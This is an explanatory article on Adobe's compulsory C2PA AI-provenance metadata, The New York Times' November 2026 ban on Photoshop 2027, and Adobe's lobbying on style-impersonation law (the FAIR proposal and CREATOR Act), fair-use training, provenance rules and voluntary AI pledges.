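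In 2024, Meta put the label "Made with AI" on pictures whose files contained certain signals, including photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools. After photographers complained, Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures it detected as AI-edited, but kept it visible on those it detected as AI-generated.

Governments are mostly still experimenting with Content Credentials. On 6 October 2026 the British government announced a trial on some of its own digital content, to run over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* directs the public to Adobe's Inspect tool to check whether a file came from an official channel. Journalists and fact-checkers might do that, but most people who see a government picture in a social media feed probably won't.

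Since September 2025, China has required covered AI services to put labels in file metadata and has required platforms to check for those labels and show a notice, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*.

### Compulsory labels since August 2026

For years Adobe presented Content Credentials in Photoshop as optional for photographers. Recording the editing history is still optional, but in August 2026 Adobe began attaching C2PA metadata automatically whenever someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool in its applications. Users cannot turn this off. The change covers images, video, audio and text, including work made with other companies' models inside Adobe's products.

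The automatic metadata records the use of AI and does not have to include the user's name. Adobe says it may contain the application and model, the date and time, a unique identifier and whether AI generated or modified the content. Adobe adds no visible label and lets platforms decide whether to show one. Work made with generative AI before the change has no automatic record unless it came from a product that was already adding one, such as the Firefly website.

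Adobe attributes the change to new transparency laws, including the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. The California law requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and the individual piece of content. These details closely match Adobe's list. California's legislature moved the law's starting date from January to August 2026. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, also set August 2026 as the starting date for its requirement that providers mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way.

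The laws give Adobe a good reason to stop users from turning off the metadata, but they may not require a label for every small edit. As adopted, the EU rule exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material. Removing a speck of dust might be exempt, but adding a crowd to an empty square clearly would not be. Adobe says in its FAQ that the labels do not apply to "traditional AI-powered features", but it does not list them.

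The result has surprised some users. One reported that Lightroom, Adobe's photo organiser and editor, still labelled pictures after a Generative Remove edit even though Content Credentials were turned off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for minor retouching.

### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and all later updates) on assignments for the paper, at least for now. The instruction came in an email from Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, a photo department deputy. The Verge and PetaPixel reported it on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson, Graham James, confirmed it to both.

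The email warned that some functions use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave metadata identifying a photograph as AI-generated. It didn't name the functions, and nobody has identified a mislabelled Times photograph. The Times allows minimal colour adjustments but no digital manipulation. A reader who saw an AI label under one of its photographs might reasonably think the scene was invented, even if the photographer had only retouched a corner of it.

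A photographer could break the rule by accident with Photoshop's Remove tool. Since October 2024 the tool has offered a setting that uses generative AI, one that does not, and an automatic one that chooses for each area of the picture. Brinsa, who gives this example, stresses that the email does not mention the tool. In his own test of Photoshop 2027, the program warned him about the AI record only when he exported the edited picture. The record also remained when he set both credential options in his preferences to "None".

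Older features also cause confusion. The Verge suggested that automated selection tools might now count as AI, which is hard to reconcile with Adobe's statement that traditional AI features do not trigger labels. The Times avoided the question by basing its ban on a version number, which a photographer on a deadline can check in seconds.

The ban probably won't keep every AI label out of the paper's files. Photoshop 2026, which the Times still allows, can also write such records, and users on Adobe's forum disagree about when it does. One says Photoshop adds the record after any generative edit, even if the user has since deleted the AI content. Another says Photoshop 27.8 let him decline the record.

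Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited, with thumbnails of the source material where possible. A reader could then see that AI had changed a patch of pavement but not the people. The manifest already distinguishes generated pictures from modified ones, but that helps only if platforms preserve the distinction.

Some photojournalists would prefer software that cannot make generative edits. Palmer (2025), a photojournalist who teaches at the University of Richmond, had asked Adobe for a "Photoshop Neutral" that could edit news pictures without fabricating anything. PetaPixel reported that the Times, a founding partner of the CAI, still supported provenance metadata. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions about the ban when the site published its story.

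## What Adobe has asked of lawmakers and promised governments

Some of the laws behind Adobe's compulsory AI labels resemble what the company asked Congress for in 2023. At the Senate hearing on 12 July that year, Rao proposed provenance requirements for everyone who makes, uses or distributes content. Rao also asked for a new federal right to let artists sue people who use AI to imitate their style, and Adobe still wants one.

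### The FAIR proposal

Copyright protects a particular picture but not the artist's style. According to Meyer, Rao argued that this gap had caused little trouble when close imitation took skill and time, but that generative AI had changed that. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI* reports that Karla Ortiz, a concept artist known for her work on Marvel films, told the senators she was concerned that people could type her name into an image generator and use the resulting pictures instead of hiring her.

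The main conditions in Rao's proposal were that the imitation be intentional and commercial. The proposal also included statutory damages, which are sums that a law sets in advance, so an artist would not have to prove how much money she had lost. That is difficult to prove when she cannot know which clients chose an imitation instead of her. By September 2023 Adobe was calling the idea the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act. Rao (2023) argued for it in *Why AI?* on the grounds that "intentional impersonation using AI tools for commercial gain isn't fair."

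Axios' *Adobe proposes anti-impersonation law* (2023) noted that Adobe had an interest both in protecting artists and in keeping new AI laws from going too far. Meyer pointed out that the proposal would benefit Adobe and its peers by targeting the impersonator rather than the company that sold the tool. Senator Thom Tillis later asked in writing who should be liable when AI output infringes copyright. Rao replied in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao* that people who deliberately impersonate an artist should be held accountable, while the toolmaker's responsibility should typically depend on its contract with the user. The imitated artist is not a party to that contract, so this approach would usually give her no claim against the toolmaker.

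### What the CREATOR Act would do

On 2 June 2026, Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, and two Democrats, Yvette Clarke of New York and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, introduced a much more detailed version, the *CREATOR Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create a right separate from copyright and trademark. Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* described Adobe as championing it.

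| | Rao's 2023 proposal | CREATOR Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI imitation of an artist's work or style | Still images made wholly or materially with AI |
| State of mind | Intentional | Knowing |
| Commercial purpose | Required | Sale or any other public distribution |
| Toolmakers | Mostly a matter for contracts | Liable only if they both configure a system to impersonate artists and promote it for that |
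| Statutory damages | Yes, no amounts | $10,000–$100,000 per work; $50,000–$150,000 for wilful violations |
| Term | Not stated | The artist's life plus 10 years, renewable to 50 years after death |

The definition of "stylistic impersonation" has two parts. First, someone must have intentionally configured, prompted or marketed an AI system to emulate the distinctive visual characteristics the public associates with an artist. Second, the image must reproduce a combination of those characteristics in a way likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work. An artist could therefore win without showing that anyone was confused.

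The bill excludes genres, artistic movements, commonly used styles and general influence. It also has exceptions for criticism, teaching, news, documentaries, and parody that comments on the artist, unless the user is commercially exploiting an imitation meant to mislead. The bill protects websites that host users' images if they remove material promptly after a valid notice and have a policy for repeat offenders. They do not have to monitor uploads.

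Suppose a seller types a living illustrator's name into a general-purpose image generator and offers 40 of the results as posters. The name in the prompt is evidence of intent. The illustrator would still have to show that the posters share a recognisable combination of features, such as her thick, uneven outlines and flat pink skies, and that they would mislead buyers or affect her market. A note saying "not by the artist" would help the seller argue that buyers weren't misled, but not that her market was unaffected. If she won, a court could award between $400,000 and $4 million in statutory damages, or up to $6 million if it found the violation wilful.

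The company that made the generator would owe her nothing, because under the bill the ability to produce such pictures does not by itself create liability. The marketplace would not be liable if it took the posters down after her notice. The bill would give her no claim against someone who painted the same posters by hand. If the seller had described her outlines and skies without typing her name, the bill could still apply, but she would probably need the seller's prompts to prove it.

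She might also struggle to pay for the case. The CREATOR Act provides for statutory damages, but not for a winning artist to recover her lawyers' fees. People harmed by knowingly false takedown notices can recover theirs. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 report on AI replicas of people's voices and faces, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, warned that without statutory damages or fee awards, the cost of litigation can deter people with good claims.

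LegiScan's *CREATOR Act* (2026) listed the bill in June as referred to the House Judiciary Committee, with no amendments. The bill does not appear to have advanced since, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Arguments over protecting style

The oldest objection is that a style is an idea, and US copyright law deliberately leaves ideas free for others to use. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that later artists should be able to build on stylistic elements. The Office accepted that AI imitation can do serious harm, and quoted a commenter who said that in November 2023 the top Google result for the artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her work. But it also thought that in most cases a style would be hard to define apart from particular works. It did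 not recommend including style in a federal law on digital replicas "at this time", according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office recommends the creation of a federal right*. The Office noted that copyright might already provide a remedy when an output copies protected parts of a specific picture.

Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* replies that artists have always influenced one another, but that AI automates imitation at a speed and scale the law was not designed for. The company says the bill targets people who knowingly fake an artist's identity for money, not those who take inspiration from the artist's work. It gives the example of Fabiola Lara, a Philadelphia illustrator. An AI platform approached her with generated imitations of her work to show off its technology. The bill might not help her. If the platform was a general-purpose system, she would have to show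 that it had been set up to imitate her in particular and marketed that way, or that showing her the samples was itself commercial exploitation.

Proof would also be difficult in more typical cases. Van Duyne told Axios that artists should not have to register a style, because an ordinary observer could recognise an imitation. Such an observer could probably tell whether two pictures look alike, but it is much harder to tell whether the features they share belong to one illustrator or to a whole school of children's book art. The bill protects only an individual's style. Clarke suggested an independent arbitrator to assess claims, but the bill does not create one.

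Smith (2026) draws a comparison with music in *Copping My Style*. Marvin Gaye's estate sued over the song "Blurred Lines" because it copied the general feel of one of Gaye's recordings, and musicians now sometimes give others a songwriting credit in advance to avoid a suit. Smith expects similar disputes over pictures, many of them brought by estates. The bill reduces this risk by covering only AI-made images that deliberately target an artist. But many illustrators now use generative tools for part of a picture, so the exception for human work may protect fewer of them each year.

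The bill is broader than Adobe's summary, which says it focuses on commercial impersonation and does not restrict "fan work". The bill also covers public distribution "whether for sale or otherwise", which includes posting a picture online for free, and it has no exception for fans. A fan whose AI pictures affected an artist's market could face a court order or a claim for actual losses, though the statutory damages seem to require commercial activity.

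Takedown notices could also suppress legitimate speech. A complainant needs only a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, while a user who wants the picture back must respond under penalty of perjury, and the website may then wait 10 to 14 business days before restoring it. The bill does set damages of at least $5,000 for each knowing misrepresentation, which may include failing to assess a picture properly. But a cautious website would still find it easier to delete a picture than to decide whether it imitates someone's style.

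Smith suspects that Adobe wants to license artists' styles, and notes that the company does not say so. But Rao told the Senate in 2023 that Adobe was testing a model that would let people pay to create work in a participating artist's style. That business would be worth more if it were illegal to imitate the artist without a licence, and the CREATOR Act allows the right to be licensed. Adobe may want to protect artists and also expect to profit from doing so. The right can also be assigned to someone else, so an illustrator with little bargaining power could sign her style away to a publisher.

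### Fair use and licensed training data

The CREATOR Act would not stop a company from training on an artist's work without consent, as The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* pointed out. No one could sue under the bill's new right over training alone. Under the bill, a system's ability to produce lookalike pictures would also not be evidence that its developer trained it on the artist's work. Developers might try to use this evidence provision in copyright cases, although the bill also states that it does not limit copyright.

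Rao testified in 2023 that training would typically be a transformative use, and Adobe made a similar argument to the Copyright Office in a comment that autumn. The passage Davis quotes in *AI companies have all kinds of arguments against paying for copyrighted content* relies on *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade, a games company, had copied Sega's software to learn how to make games that worked on Sega's console. The court ruled that this intermediate copying was fair use. Adobe stressed that Accolade had been looking for unprotected functional information, and that the public got more independently designed games as a result.

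In the analogy, a developer copies pictures to learn unprotected facts about them, and the public gets more pictures. The analogy is weakest where the new pictures replace the old ones. Adobe told the Copyright Office that new competing games were the kind of creative growth copyright was meant to promote, but it told the Senate that AI pictures competing directly with the original artist do economic harm. The two claims are compatible if the harm comes only from deliberate imitation, though losing work to generic AI pictures might not seem much different to an illustrator.

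Some customers objected to the comment. In *Request for Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a thread on Adobe's support forum, one argued that Adobe's promise not to train on customers' files meant little if the company thought anyone could train on the same work once it was posted elsewhere. Nancy O'Shea, a volunteer on the forum, replied that the comment did not say this and that Adobe had paid Stock contributors for Firefly's training. Her point about payments addressed Adobe's own conduct but not the customer's objection to the legal rule Adobe was supporting, which would help companies that pay nothing.

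Rao told the Senate that it was unfair to train on an artist's work to produce outputs that then displace the artist, but did not call scraping unfair in itself. In answer to Tillis, Rao urged the government to support access to training data "through fair use or other means", and noted that Japan, the European Union and others had loosened their copyright rules for this purpose. Adobe's policy is therefore to let developers use a lot of data and to give artists a remedy against some of the results. Jace Johnson, who runs the company's government affairs, says in *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, Adobe's paid statement on Axios, that courts will probably allow AI systems to train on some copyrighted works, so lawmakers should concentrate on outputs.

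Adobe can hold this view and still market Firefly as trained on licensed data, since a company may pay to license data it believes it could legally use without a license. Holding both positions also protects Adobe whichever way the courts rule. If they reject fair use, rivals that scraped the web will face large claims, and Firefly will look like the safer purchase. If they accept it, Firefly loses part of its legal advantage, but Adobe can train on far more data and has a defence for its language models. Adobe's argument that unlicensed training is legal may matter to artists who choose the company because they oppose the practice.

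Rao also favoured fairly light disclosure rules. When Tillis asked whether AI companies should publish records of everything they train on, Rao suggested requiring only the names of any datasets that have them, or an accurate description of the types of data. Even such descriptions can be unclear. In some answers, Rao said Adobe had trained the first Firefly model only on Stock images, but in others Rao also mentioned openly licensed and public-domain material.

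### Provenance rules and other AI laws

Adobe has asked for more regulation of provenance than of training. Rao wanted Congress to require any product or platform that receives provenance metadata to preserve and display it. Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI* quotes Rao telling senators that Congress could "mandate the carrying of a tag like that". This rule would stop websites from deleting Content Credentials. Social networks would have to do most of the new work, and Adobe's tools would become more useful.

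In 2024 Adobe joined OpenAI and Microsoft in supporting AB 3211, a California bill that would have required AI companies to add provenance data to generated media and large platforms to label it. The bill failed to reach a final vote that year, but the California AI Transparency Act passed. Adobe has been less keen on visible marks on images. Louise Pentland, its chief legal officer, prefers metadata or QR-style checks because they leave an artist's work intact, according to TechRadar's *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection*.

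Adobe supports its case with its Future of Trust study, a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Large majorities said they worried about altered or misleading content online. Adobe sponsored the survey, and worry about fakes does not show that people would check or understand a credential. In questions he sent to Rao, Tillis cited another survey, in which nearly 80% of consumers wanted companies to disclose the use of AI. Rao agreed with those consumers.

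Rao recommended rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about health, jobs, housing and finance, and opposed applying the same standards to every general-purpose system. Most image generation would presumably count as low risk under this approach.

### Likeness and the NO FAKES Act

Congress has made more progress on protecting voices and faces than on protecting style. The NO FAKES Act would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or visual likeness. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, which sent it to the full Senate. Galindo (2026) reported that in November Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it while lawmakers debated its effect on free speech. The bill faces the same January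 deadline as the CREATOR Act.

Adobe's position on the NO FAKES Act is unclear. The company has publicly supported a different bill on likeness and voice, Representative Darrell Issa's Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA). Adobe's *An artist’s style is precious* (2024), published the week PADRA was introduced, welcomed the bill as a sign of momentum. In the later statement on Axios, Adobe endorses PADRA by name without mentioning NO FAKES, and asks for a broader right that would also cover style.

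The EFF has argued that NO FAKES would lead websites to remove lawful material, and that its exceptions for parody and commentary would do little to help people who cannot afford to go to court. It also objected to a provision that would let a complainant get a user's identity through a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's involvement or any proof. The CREATOR Act has no such provision, but relying on its exceptions in court would be just as expensive.

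### Voluntary pledges

Adobe signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments on 12 September 2023, in a second group that included Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI. Signatories promised to test their systems before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated. The promise to label AI-generated content is the easiest to check, and Adobe has largely kept it by attaching credentials to Firefly's output. Outsiders have much less evidence about the testing and security promises. The commitments included no penalty for companies that broke them.

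Adobe had already endorsed a code of practice for synthetic media from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations. The code, published in February 2023, recommends that those who build, create and distribute such media disclose it and avoid harmful uses. Firefly's credentials meet part of the disclosure recommendation.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Adobe and 19 other technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The companies agreed to work on provenance and detection tools, respond to deceptive content on their own platforms and tell the public about their policies. Adobe was already developing its most obvious contribution, Content Credentials, so the accord probably changed its plans little. The promise to respond to deceptive content applied more to the social networks.

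That month Adobe also joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up to help develop guidelines for testing AI and labelling its output. Members agreed to contribute expertise but did not commit to meeting a safety standard. Rao told Tillis that Adobe had earlier helped NIST develop its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, and recommended that governments start from existing frameworks like it when they write new rules.
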